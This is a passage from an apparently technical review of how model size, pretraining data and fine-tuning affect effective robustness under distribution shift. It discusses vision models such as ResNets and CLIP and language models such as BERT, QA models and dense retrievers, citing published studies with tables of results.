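The smaller range comes from a fifteenfold increase in parameters, and the larger one from a tenfold increase in both images and steps. There is no obvious way to equate these increases, and a different pair of networks would have given a different range, so the comparison doesn't show that data matter more than size.

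Extra size generally helped more when the dataset was larger and the training longer. The exception was long training on a small part of ImageNet-21k, where ResNet-101x3 could make more errors than ResNet-50. ResNet-101x3 also did worse after 1.1 million steps than after 457,000, unless it had all 13 million images. Djolonga and colleagues think the likely cause is overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. ResNet-101x3 has fifteen times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so it can store far more of these peculiarities, and 900 passes over the same images give it many chances to learn them.

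With JFT images the problem was much milder. Training for 1.1 million steps often gave higher accuracy than training for 457,000, even with only 1 million or 5 million images. So the number of images can't alone determine when extra size becomes harmful. The kind of images or labels presumably matters too, though the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Fewer errors or more robustness?

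A network that makes up to 20% fewer errors under shift is useful, but whether it has effective robustness depends on how much its ID accuracy rose. Djolonga and colleagues don't calculate effective robustness for the grid.

Movement along the accuracy trend could produce the whole gain. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted the trend between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and obtained

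logit(OOD) = 0.9225 · logit(ID) − 0.4896.

Suppose a larger network raises ID accuracy from 76% to 80%, which removes 16.7% of the ID errors. If the network follows the trend, OOD accuracy rises from 64.0% to 68.8%, which removes 13.3% of the OOD errors. That reduction is well inside the reported range of 5% to 20%, even though the network has no effective robustness. A 20% reduction would raise OOD accuracy to 71.2%, 2.4 points above the trend. The reported range is therefore compatible with no effective robustness or a modest amount.

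Djolonga and colleagues make a stronger claim. After comparing 39 existing models, they conclude that increasing model and data scale improves accuracy under shift disproportionately, while improving ImageNet accuracy only marginally. But what counts as disproportionate depends on the test, and ImageNet-A scores rise so steeply with ImageNet accuracy that almost any improvement will look disproportionate. The models also differ in data and training method as well as size.

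A statistical analysis of the same models gives somewhat better evidence that ImageNet accuracy doesn't fully explain scores on shifted tests. For each test, Djolonga and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the models' scores from ImageNet accuracy, then looked for patterns in the remaining differences. They found one pattern, shared across tests, that was stronger than chance would produce. It could reflect real effective robustness in some of the models. It could also result from fitting a straight line, because the trend in plain accuracy is usually curved and models at the extremes would depart from the line together.

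To find out what larger networks do differently, the researchers made a test called SI-Score by cutting 614 objects out of photographs and pasting them onto 867 backgrounds. This let them change an object's position, size or rotation while leaving everything else alone. ResNet-101x3 was less sensitive than ResNet-50 to all three changes. More pretraining data made both networks less sensitive, especially the larger one. The improvement was greatest for small objects, those covering 10% to 20% of the picture.

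These pasted pictures suggest a plausible mechanism, although they aren't a natural distribution shift. A network that recognizes a chair only when it is large and central will do badly on ObjectNet, where objects appear in unusual poses and cluttered rooms. However, the measure divides accuracy at each position by accuracy at the best positions. This ratio tends to rise with overall accuracy, as retention does, so part of the larger network's apparent steadiness could come from its higher accuracy.

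Differences in image resolution can also look like an effect of model size. When Djolonga and colleagues chose the best test resolution for each existing model, accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A usually rose substantially. Fine-tuning at the test resolution often added more, although it barely helped on ImageNet. On the video tests, higher resolution helped small networks but not large ones, so a large network's apparent advantage there depends partly on the small network's resolution. The networks in the grid avoid this problem because they were all fine-tuned at the same resolution.

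### Networks with equal ID accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) happens to include two comparisons of a smaller and a larger network with almost the same in-distribution accuracy.

The researchers built JANuS, a collection of training images that covers 100 ImageNet classes and draws on four sources: ImageNet, with over 50,000 new photographs that they checked by hand; OpenImages, a labeled dataset; and the captioned datasets LAION and YFCC. They trained networks from scratch on different amounts of this data, for 256 passes each, and averaged accuracy over four shifted tests: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches, all restricted to the same classes.

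To test size, they trained a ResNet-26, a ResNet-50 and an enlarged ResNet-50 called ResNet-50x4. (In their results for 250,000 images, the largest network has the label RN264, which almost certainly means ResNet-50x4.)

| Network | Training images | ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | about 250,000 | 85.8% | 47.6% | 38.2 |
| ResNet-50 | about 250,000 | 90.4% | 51.2% | 39.2 |
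| ResNet-50x4 | about 250,000 | 90.3% | 50.1% | 40.2 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.6% | 25.2 |
| ResNet-50x4 | about 1.2 million | 90.9% | 65.8% | 25.1 |

ResNet-50 is more accurate than ResNet-26 by 4.6 points on in-distribution (ID) pictures and 3.6 points on out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures, so the gap between ID and OOD accuracy doesn't shrink. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-50x4 changes ID accuracy by only 0.1 points on either dataset. OOD accuracy falls by 1.1 points on the smaller dataset and rises by 0.2 on the larger. These results show no sign that the larger network is more robust at equal ID accuracy.

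More data made a much bigger difference. With the larger dataset, ResNet-50 gained 14.4 points under shift but only 0.4 on the ID test. Its accuracy rose by 19 points on sketches and 22 on ImageNet-R, compared with 3 on ImageNet-V2. This suggests the extra images helped mostly because they came from more varied sources, since LAION and YFCC contain many kinds of pictures from the web. Results from ordinary ImageNet, which has about as many images as the larger JANuS dataset, support this reading. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 95.6% on the ID test and 50.5% under shift, which was higher on the ID test but 15 points lower under shift than the one trained on the larger JANuS dataset.

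ResNet-50 and ResNet-50x4 were equal overall but differed on individual tests. With both training datasets, ResNet-50x4 was better on ImageNet-A and worse on sketches and ImageNet-R. Its lead on ImageNet-A was 3.7 points with the larger dataset. But ImageNet-A's pictures were filtered using a ResNet-50, which may put another ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. The test also uses only 35 of ImageNet-A's 200 classes, or roughly 1,300 pictures, so the 3.7-point difference could partly be due to chance.

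When the training set was very small (120,000 images or fewer), Feuer and colleagues found that extra parameters could lower OOD accuracy. This agrees with the overfitting in Djolonga's grid, but these networks had no separate pretraining stage that could be responsible. The procedure might understate the harm, because Feuer and colleagues tested each network every 32 passes through the training data and reported only its best result, which would hide any later decline.

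The same researchers also compared more than 650 existing models, and there size looks far more impressive:

| Parameters | Models in the collection | Among the 100 most robust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 438 | 13 | 3% |
| 50 to 100 million | 126 | 33 | 26% |
| Over 100 million | 86 | 54 | 63% |

"Robust" here means high average OOD accuracy. The larger models often differ in data and design too, and the contrast with the JANuS results shows how much these other differences can contribute. However, the JANuS networks cover a narrower range of sizes, so their results might not show an effect that appears only in much larger networks.

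A model's design clearly matters too. A small vision transformer with about 88% as many parameters as ResNet-50 reached only 46.4% under shift on the larger JANuS dataset, against 65.6% for ResNet-50. Its ID accuracy was also lower, at 82.3%. But VOLO-D5, a newer transformer trained only on ImageNet, scored 55% on sketches, while the older convolutional network VGG-16 scored 25%. Feuer and colleagues argue that such designs no longer follow the old ImageNet trend on every shift. If they are right, a large modern network compared with a trend fitted to pre-2021 models could show effective robustness that really comes from its design.

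### Robustness that disappears during fine-tuning

The JANuS networks were trained from scratch, but researchers often fine-tune a pretrained network instead. The apparent effect of size can then depend on when during fine-tuning they test the network. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and measured effective robustness after every pass through the data.

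The pretrained networks' effective robustness peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. On ImageNet-V2, it had vanished by the end. Randomly initialized networks never had significant effective robustness.

Andreassen and colleagues compared ResNets of three sizes, all pretrained on JFT, and found that the larger ones reached higher peaks of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 during fine-tuning. Because the pretraining dataset was the same, this is some of the best evidence that size can add effective robustness. But size seems to have increased a benefit of pretraining that networks trained from scratch lack. The larger networks' advantage was also gone by the end of fine-tuning.

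Effective robustness can fall while the network improves on both tests. Here is an invented example using the trend that Andreassen and colleagues fitted:

| Stage of fine-tuning | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy on the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partway | 70% | 61.0% | 57.2% | 3.8 points |
| End | 82% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 0 |

OOD accuracy rises by 10 points, but the OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy rises by 14. The finished network is still the better one to use. Losing the 3.8-point advantage over the prediction matters if the network could have kept it while reaching 82% on ImageNet, which would have given 75.1% under shift.

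Andreassen and colleagues looked for a way to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning and didn't find one. In one attempt, they mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data so that the network would forget less. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 normally fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With the mixed data it kept 63% on ImageNet, but its effective robustness was no better. Changing the class labels and varying the difficulty of the examples during training didn't help either.

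The mismatched ID test that Shi and colleagues described may explain part of the rise and fall. Early in fine-tuning, a network pretrained on JFT has had little training on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy understates its general ability. As fine-tuning continues, ImageNet becomes its true ID test and the mismatch fades. Andreassen and colleagues didn't check this with a second ID test drawn from JFT, so it remains a guess.

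Their analysis of individual predictions suggests that the peak isn't only an artifact, though. Among ordinary classifiers, a less accurate one rarely gets right a picture that a more accurate one gets wrong. The toy model of the accuracy trend assumes a stronger version of this pattern. Pretrained networks at peak robustness break the pattern more often. About 4.8% of ImageNet's test pictures were misclassified by every ordinary model in the comparison, and a large network at its peak got 10% of them right. The 237 pictures it got right came from 198 classes, and the researchers saw nothing that the pictures had in common.

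ResNet-152x4, the largest network they fine-tuned on ImageNet, ended with no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but still had some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. This fits the finding of Cohen-Wang and colleagues that pretraining helps mainly with unfamiliar kinds of pictures. It also means that networks of different sizes could still differ in effective robustness on those two tests after fine-tuning is complete.

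Djolonga and colleagues fine-tuned every network for 20,000 steps of 512 images, or about eight passes over ImageNet. Their networks had therefore probably reached the late stage of fine-tuning, when similar networks in the study by Andreassen and colleagues had little or no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The larger network's advantage on ImageNet-V2 probably came mostly from higher ID accuracy. On ObjectNet, some of its advantage could have been effective robustness.

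Pretraining data had a similar effect to model size. In experiments with CIFAR-10, the peak was higher for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k than for those pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, and higher still for those pretrained on JFT. It also rose as a ResNet-101x3 was pretrained on a larger share of JFT, then leveled off. Andreassen and colleagues suspect it leveled off because they gave every network the same number of pretraining steps, too few to make full use of the largest datasets. If they are right, the benefit of more data is larger than they measured.

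### Pretraining data and photographs from wildlife cameras

Effective robustness doesn't always vanish with fine-tuning, and the clearest exception is on iWildCam, a set of photographs of 182 kinds of animal taken by automatic wildlife cameras. The ID test uses photographs from the same cameras as the training set, taken on different days, and the OOD test uses photographs from cameras in other places. Miller and colleagues had found that models pretrained on ImageNet follow a higher trend on this task than models trained from scratch. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues investigated which properties of the pretraining data raise the trend in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023).

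Researchers changed one property of the pretraining data at a time, fine-tuned several kinds of network on about 130,000 iWildCam photographs, and compared the trends. They measured performance by macro F1, which averages the scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

The number of pretraining images affected robustness most. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave roughly the same robustness as no pretraining. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number of iWildCam photographs used for fine-tuning, gave clearly higher robustness, and larger subsets raised it further. The pattern was similar for ImageNet and for iNaturalist, a dataset of plants, animals and other organisms.

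Most other changes had surprisingly little effect:

- Pretraining on ImageNet's 600 classes of objects gave about the same effective robustness as pretraining on its 400 classes of animals, although the final task involves only animals.
- With the total number of images fixed, having four times as many classes was no better than having four times as many images per class.
- Drawing each broad class from a third as many subclasses made no noticeable difference.
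- Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones lowered the trend slightly. Merging them into just five lowered it more, but the networks were still more robust than those trained from scratch.

The kind of pretraining image mattered when the images differed greatly. Pretraining on computer-generated fractals helped much less than pretraining on the same number of photographs. Realistic pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images but slightly worse at a million.

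These experiments don't fully separate the amount of data from the amount of training. Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained every network for 90 passes over its dataset, whatever the dataset's size, so a network trained on 25,000 images took about one fiftieth as many training steps as one trained on the full 1.28 million. Some of the apparent benefit of more images could come from longer training. Djolonga's grid, which varied images and steps separately, shows that both can matter.

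The experiments are weaker evidence about size, because they include no family of networks that differ only in parameter count. But the networks they include range from AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters, to MobileNet-V3, which was designed for phones and has only a few million. With the same ImageNet pretraining, all the networks had results fairly close to one trend. Parameter count could therefore have had a large effect on robustness in this task only if the differences in design cancelled it.

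Ramanujan and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned several CLIP models on iWildCam, including three vision transformers that OpenAI had pretrained on 400 million captioned pictures. All of them lay on the same trend as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Neither CLIP's size nor its larger dataset raised the trend further, so the benefit of more pretraining data seems to level off, at least for this shift. This limits the main finding about data quantity, which is strongest for small pretraining sets.

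Ramanujan and colleagues tested their ImageNet-pretrained networks at different points in fine-tuning and found that they stayed near the pretrained trend, with no consistent rise or fall. This result can be reconciled with that of Andreassen and colleagues because the baselines differ. Andreassen and colleagues measured height above a trend made mostly of models trained from scratch, while this check measured distance from a trend of models that already had ImageNet pretraining. The advantage of pretraining lasts on iWildCam, where fine-tuned models remain above the trend for models trained from scratch.

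Nobody knows what makes iWildCam different. On a set of satellite photographs, pretraining gives no such lasting advantage. On DomainNet, which contains pictures in different styles, such as drawings and photographs, Ramanujan and colleagues found an advantage for some pairs of styles but not others. A result about model size on one of these shifts could easily fail to hold on another.

### What made CLIP robust

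CLIP has much higher zero-shot accuracy under distribution shift than ordinary ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Because CLIP differs from these models in many ways, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022): the number of training images, the kind of training images, the use of captions in training, the use of captions in testing, and CLIP's *contrastive* objective, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption and not with others.

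Fang and colleagues left model size out of the five because OpenAI had already reported that size and architecture didn't affect the robustness of its CLIP models. That report deserves some caution, because CLIP models of different sizes can lie on one line even if the larger ones are more robust.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed one set of pictures with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they traced 463,622 of its training images back to the site and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. For 94% of the pictures, this text contained the name of the class. They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network on the pictures and captions, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on the pictures and labels.

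Learning from captions does not seem to explain CLIP's robustness. The best version of the model that learned from captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNet-V2. The trend fitted by Andreassen and colleagues predicts 23.0% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so captions can have added only about one point of effective robustness.

An accuracy of 31.5% is very low, and Feuer and colleagues objected that captions might help only once a model is much better. They compared captions with labels at higher accuracy using their JANuS networks, and captions still gave no advantage. They also trained a ResNet-50 without captions on 2.4 million pictures, and it was about as robust as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million. However, a larger CLIP model had labeled the 2.4 million pictures, so their ResNet-50 may have benefited indirectly from CLIP's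 much larger training set.

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing language from training on captioned pictures. They trained an image network on 15 million pictures from YFCC without their captions. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and used the matches as ordinary labels. The resulting network used no language model and was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP on the same dataset.

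They conclude from these and further experiments that the diversity of CLIP's training images is the main cause of its robustness. A result from Andreassen and colleagues supports this conclusion. They took a ResNet pretrained on JFT, which uses class labels, and matched its classes to ImageNet's without fine-tuning. It had about as much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as zero-shot CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. So neither captions nor a contrastive objective is necessary for that level of robustness. But both models had broad training data and no fine-tuning on ImageNet, so the mismatch that Shi and colleagues identified could inflate both results.

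Fang and colleagues' argument that the size of CLIP's training set can't explain its robustness is weaker. They infer this from the finding that training on random subsets of ImageNet lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. But those images come from the same distribution as the ID test, so removing some of them only makes the model worse at a familiar task. CLIP's captioned images come from elsewhere, so they are more like the pretraining sets that Andreassen, Ramanujan and their colleagues varied. In those experiments, smaller random samples of the pretraining images gave less effective robustness than larger ones. The number of images from a broader source can therefore affect effective robustness even when the number of ImageNet images doesn't.

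## Comparisons of language models on shifted tasks

Researchers can often build a natural shift from existing text data. Yelp lists each restaurant's cuisine, so they can train a model to tell positive reviews of Chinese restaurants from negative ones, then test it on reviews of Italian restaurants. They can also train on one dataset and test on another that shares the same task. For example, they can pair SST-2, which contains short excerpts from professional film reviews, with IMDb, which contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers, and train on either one. When no suitable dataset exists, researchers can collect new examples, as Miller and colleagues did when they extended SQuAD to Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

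In these comparisons, "in-distribution" usually refers to the fine-tuning data. Nearly all the models had already been pretrained on general text, which may well have included film reviews.

### BERT models in 2020

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) built shifts from seven text datasets and found that pretrained transformers usually lost much less performance under shift than older networks. But the drop was no smaller for larger versions of BERT, or of the related model ALBERT, than for smaller versions. In image tests reported the same year, by contrast, Hendrycks's group found that a larger ResNet lost less accuracy on paintings and toys.

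The clearest comparison is between BERT-Base (12 layers, about 110 million parameters) and BERT-Large (24 layers, about 340 million), which Google pretrained on the same text. The table gives their scores on the shifts that caused the largest changes.

| Fine-tuning data → shifted test | Base, ID | Base, OOD | Base, gap | Large, ID | Large, OOD | Large, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 91.9 | 87.5 | 4.4 | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
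| IMDb → SST-2 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 4.3 |
| Picture captions → video captions | 91.8 | 89.5 | 2.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 2.3 |
| Video captions → picture captions | 92.4 | 85.8 | 6.6 | 93.9 | 86.8 | 7.1 |
| Headlines → news sentences | 87.0 | 69.9 | 17.1 | 88.3 | 63.6 | 24.7 |
| News sentences → headlines | 78.8 | 73.0 | 5.8 | 81.6 | 71.7 | 9.9 |
| CNN → Daily Mail | 53.2 | 46.7 | 6.6 | 67.2 | 59.8 | 7.4 |
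| Daily Mail → CNN | 48.2 | 51.8 | −3.6 | 61.2 | 65.5 | −4.3 |

The film-review scores are accuracies. For captions, headlines and news sentences, the model judges how similar two sentences are, and the score is the correlation with human judgments, times 100. The last two rows give the percentage of reading questions that the model answered exactly right. (Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the scores shown because of rounding.)

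BERT-Large did better than BERT-Base on six of the eight shifted tests. But the gap between its in-distribution and shifted performance was wider than BERT-Base's in five cases and the same in two.

At these accuracies, the gap between original and shifted accuracy normally shrinks as models improve along the trend, so an unchanged gap can be a slightly bad sign. If the trend had a slope of 1 on the logit scale, BERT-Large's higher accuracy on SST-2 would predict 90.0% on IMDb, but the model reached only 88.3%. In the other direction, from IMDb to SST-2, the trend would predict 89.2%, and the model reached 88.6%. The true slope for these shifts is unknown, though, and repeating the fine-tuning could change differences this small.

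The news rows show another weakness of the gap as a measure. Models trained on Daily Mail articles did better on CNN articles than on Daily Mail articles, presumably because the CNN questions are easier. A better comparison keeps the test fixed and changes the training source. On the CNN test, BERT-Base scored 53.2 after training on CNN and 51.8 after training on the Daily Mail, a drop of 1.4 points. On the Daily Mail test, its drop was 1.5 points. BERT-Large dropped 1.7 and 1.4 points on the same two tests. The larger model answered 13 or 14 more questions in every hundred correctly, but the shift lowered both models' scores by about the same amount.

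Pretraining data seemed to matter more than model size. RoBERTa has roughly the same design and size as BERT-Large but was trained on more text. RoBERTa lost 2.8 points from SST-2 to IMDb, compared with 5.3 for BERT-Large, and 2.9 points from news sentences to headlines, compared with 9.9. The two models' training recipes also differ in other ways, so the extra text may not explain the whole difference. The amount of text also can't be the only factor, because models built on GloVe, an older set of word representations, were much less robust than BERT even though GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on 3 billion.

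This result is now mostly of historical interest because it rests on a few BERT and ALBERT models that are tiny by current standards, and on a measure that doesn't account for in-distribution accuracy.

### A trend for question answering

Measuring effective robustness requires many more models. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the in-distribution test and the average F1 on 15 other datasets as the out-of-distribution score. Those datasets included Miller's four, as well as questions about medical articles, film plots and school textbooks, and questions from English exams in China.

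The models also differed in how they learned the task. In the usual fine-tuning, engineers add a new final layer that marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage. In *prompt fine-tuning*, they add no layer, and the model learns to write out the answer as text. *In-context learning* leaves the parameters unchanged, and the user puts one or more solved examples in the prompt before the new question.

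Models fine-tuned in the usual way lay close to a single trend, regardless of architecture. Two training methods designed to improve robustness didn't lift models above it, and neither did methods that update only a small fraction of the parameters.

Awadalla and colleagues isolated the effect of size by comparing BERT models with one another and GPT-2 models with one another, keeping architecture and pretraining text the same. They found no strong relation between parameter count and effective robustness, which supports the 2020 conclusion with a better measure. They fine-tuned most models only once, but six runs of RoBERTa-Large gave nearly the same effective robustness, so random variation between runs probably isn't hiding a large effect.

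Zero-shot and in-context models were well above the trend. But the best in-context model had about the same OOD score as the best fine-tuned one and scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD, so being above the trend doesn't make these models better to use. Part of their apparent robustness could also come from the mismatch that Shi and colleagues described in vision. A model that was never trained on SQuAD, or was given only a few examples from it, should have little advantage on SQuAD over the other datasets.

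In-context models followed a separate trend, with SQuAD scores predicting out-of-distribution scores well. Increasing size could therefore raise both scores along this trend, as it does along the first. On SearchQA, however, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, zero-shot and in-context models generally lost their advantage. Two of the largest, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT, kept it. A benefit of size may therefore appear on some shifts but not show up in the average.

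A more striking exception appeared among models trained on only 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples. These models were near the main trend with the usual fine-tuning but above it with prompt fine-tuning, and GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B were even further above it.

Those two models have over a billion parameters each, more than any other model in the few-shot comparison. But both are also GPT-style models, which generate text from left to right, while many of the others have a different architecture. Awadalla and colleagues could not tell whether size or architecture was responsible, and suggested testing other large models, such as T5. The pretraining text could also be responsible, because models with different architectures were trained on different corpora.

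As the number of SQuAD training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the GPT models improved on SQuAD but lost effective robustness. In their vision experiments, Andreassen and colleagues saw a similar pattern late in fine-tuning. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, found that fine-tuning large language models raised ID accuracy but greatly lowered OOD performance. So in some cases fine-tuning reduces OOD performance itself as well as effective robustness.

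### Comparing models at equal ID accuracy

A large model usually needs fewer labeled examples than a small one to reach the same in-distribution accuracy. This might make it more robust if training on those examples teaches a model the quirks of one dataset. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on 14 datasets in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*

The researchers needed small and large models with equal in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is hard to arrange directly, so they fine-tuned each model on different-sized samples of the training data, plotted its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy against its ID accuracy, and interpolated between the points. In a hypothetical example, a small model scores 80% ID and 70% OOD after training on a small sample, and 84% ID and 74% OOD after training on a larger one. Its estimated OOD accuracy at 82% ID is therefore 72%. If a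 large model's estimated OOD accuracy at 82% ID is 75%, the large model is 3 points more robust.

This design doesn't rely on a trend fitted to unrelated models. Liu and colleagues also chose the training settings separately for every combination of model and sample size, so a poor learning rate shouldn't put one size at a disadvantage.

The study compared five sizes of BERT, from BERT-Tiny (2 layers and about 4 million parameters) to BERT-Large. To vary the pretraining data, it used versions of RoBERTa trained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. The tasks were sentiment analysis, question answering and *natural language inference* (NLI), in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

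| Change | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Little effect | Substantially more robust | Little effect |
| More pretraining text | More robust | More robust | No significant effect |

These results are averages over the shifted tests. Larger models needed fewer labeled examples on every task, but were more robust on only one. The larger model in each comparison had trained on fewer labeled examples, so if seeing less in-distribution data improves robustness, the comparison favored the larger model. Even so, size made little difference to robustness on inference or question answering.

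More pretraining text helped on two of the three tasks. There was also a gain on BioASQ, a set of questions about medical articles, that isn't visible in the question-answering average. But as in Djolonga's grid, there is no common scale for comparing the hundredfold increase in text with the roughly eightyfold increase in parameters. The largest text sample, at a billion tokens, was also only about a third of the text BERT was pretrained on.

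The sentiment result seems to conflict with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that larger models did not narrow the gap on film reviews. But the only BERT models they compared were Base and Large. Liu and colleagues found that going from Base to Large added no robustness until ID accuracy on IMDb reached about 92%, so much of the benefit they saw came from increasing size among the smaller models. They suspect that BERT-Large was unstable when trained on fewer than a thousand examples.

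Both groups also found that larger models do relatively badly when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. Liu and colleagues attribute this to text length. SST-2 examples are single sentences and IMDb reviews are paragraphs, and extra parameters don't help a model handle longer text than it was trained on. ID accuracy therefore rises with size while OOD accuracy barely changes, so effective robustness falls. This explanation seems plausible, and testing the models on IMDb reviews cut to a single sentence could check it.

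In their experiments, prompt fine-tuning made BERT-Base more robust on average, but the benefit disappeared after about 1,000 training examples for natural language inference and 130 for sentiment analysis. Zero-shot models, including a much larger one from OpenAI, were on or below the trend for prompt fine-tuning. The large zero-shot advantage that Awadalla and colleagues found in question answering therefore doesn't carry over to every task.

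### A power law for document search

Another way to study size is to fit an equation to models of many sizes, as Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) did for search in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*. In *dense retrieval*, a network turns each query and document into a list of numbers, and the system ranks documents by how well their numbers match the query's.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT checkpoints with about 0.5 million to 82 million parameters, not counting token embeddings, on the same web-search data, MS MARCO, for 10,000 steps each. They tested out-of-distribution performance on BEIR, a collection of 18 search datasets on varied subjects. They repeated the experiment in Chinese with another model family.

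Their measure is *contrastive entropy*. For each query, the network scores one correct passage and 256 random ones. If s₊ is the score of the correct passage and s₁, s₂, … are the others, the measure is

−ln[ exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + Σ exp(sⱼ)) ].

The published formula omits the minus sign and the logarithm, but the researchers treat the measure as a loss, which implies the version used here. A network that gives every passage the same score assigns the correct one a probability of 1/257, for a loss of 5.5. One that assigns it a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11. The researchers average the loss over the datasets in BEIR and call the result OOD robustness. They call performance on MS MARCO itself *effectiveness*.

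Both losses closely followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (M / N)^μ + δ.

Here M, μ and δ are constants fitted to the results. The exponent μ determines how quickly the loss falls as the network grows, and δ is the loss that remains however large the network gets.

OOD loss fell more slowly than loss on MS MARCO. A related equation, which includes both model size and the amount of training data, gives a rough idea of the difference. Its exponents for model size are 0.10 for robustness and 0.38 for effectiveness, so with plentiful training data, a tenfold increase in parameters would remove about 21% of the reducible loss for robustness and 58% for effectiveness. But "robustness" here is the average of the loss on BEIR and the loss on passages that an attacker has altered, so 0.10 isn't an estimate for natural shift alone.

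Liu and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that robustness improves slowly because extra parameters bring more "vulnerable neurons". A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning rewards only success at web search, and a larger network uses some of its capacity on features of web queries that don't help elsewhere.

The fine-tuning data were the same for every size, but the analysis doesn't control for ID performance, so what it calls robustness is simply OOD performance. If both power laws hold, we can eliminate N and obtain a relation between the two losses:

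OOD loss − δ_OOD = c · (ID loss − δ_ID)^(μ_OOD / μ_ID).

This is a loss-to-loss curve, and networks of every size would lie on it. The slow improvement in OOD loss could therefore occur even if size affects OOD loss only through ID loss. Testing this would require comparing networks of different sizes that reached the same ID loss, perhaps by training the smaller ones on more data.

The researchers conclude that increasing model size mainly improves effectiveness, while adding training data mainly improves robustness. If so, a network that reached a given effectiveness through size would be less robust than one that reached it through data. However, in the equation that combines size and data, the exponent for data is 0.78 for robustness and 1.10 for effectiveness. Effectiveness therefore seems to gain more from data than robustness does, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion.

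The largest network in these experiments is also small. Liu and colleagues estimate that improving a 7-billion-parameter system by 10% on both measures would take 175 billion parameters and ten times the data. This estimate extrapolates to a network about two thousand times larger than any they trained.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, found that larger search models in the Qwen3 family tended to be more robust to misspelled or reworded queries and to misleading passages planted among the documents. This part of their study doesn't show how the larger models cope with new subjects.

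### Larger and newer model families

Some of the strongest results in favor of size come from in-context learning. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) includes an experiment with four OpenAI models. Each prompt contained film-review examples from SST-2, with unrelated words in place of the labels "positive" and "negative". The models then labeled reviews from either SST-2 or another dataset, Rotten Tomatoes.

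| Model, smallest first | Tested on SST-2 | Tested on Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 54% |
| Babbage | 91% | 63% |
| Curie | 94% | 90% |
| Davinci | 93% | 93% |

Babbage and Curie are 3 points apart on SST-2 but 27 points apart on Rotten Tomatoes, a gap that no plausible trend would predict from their in-distribution accuracies. This isn't strong evidence about natural shift, though, because SST-2 takes its sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The two datasets should be very similar, so it is strange for a model to lose 28 points between them. The smaller models may have been reacting to some difference in format. OpenAI also hasn't published enough about these four models to show that they differ only in size.

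Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested two more open families, OPT and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 128 inference examples and tested it on seven other datasets. With SNLI, a standard inference dataset, as the ID data, the smallest and largest OPT models scored as follows:

| OPT model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI (OOD) | PAWS (OOD) |
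|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 94.2% | 78.6% | 50.6% |
| 30 billion parameters | 96.1% | 86.0% | 49.7% |

On MNLI, which covers many genres of writing, the gap fell from 15.6 to 10.1 points. A trend with slope 1 predicts 84.8% for the larger model, which accounts for most of that drop. The remaining 1.2 points are well within the variation of about 4 points between training runs. On PAWS, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, both models were no better than chance, although one was eleven times as large as the other.

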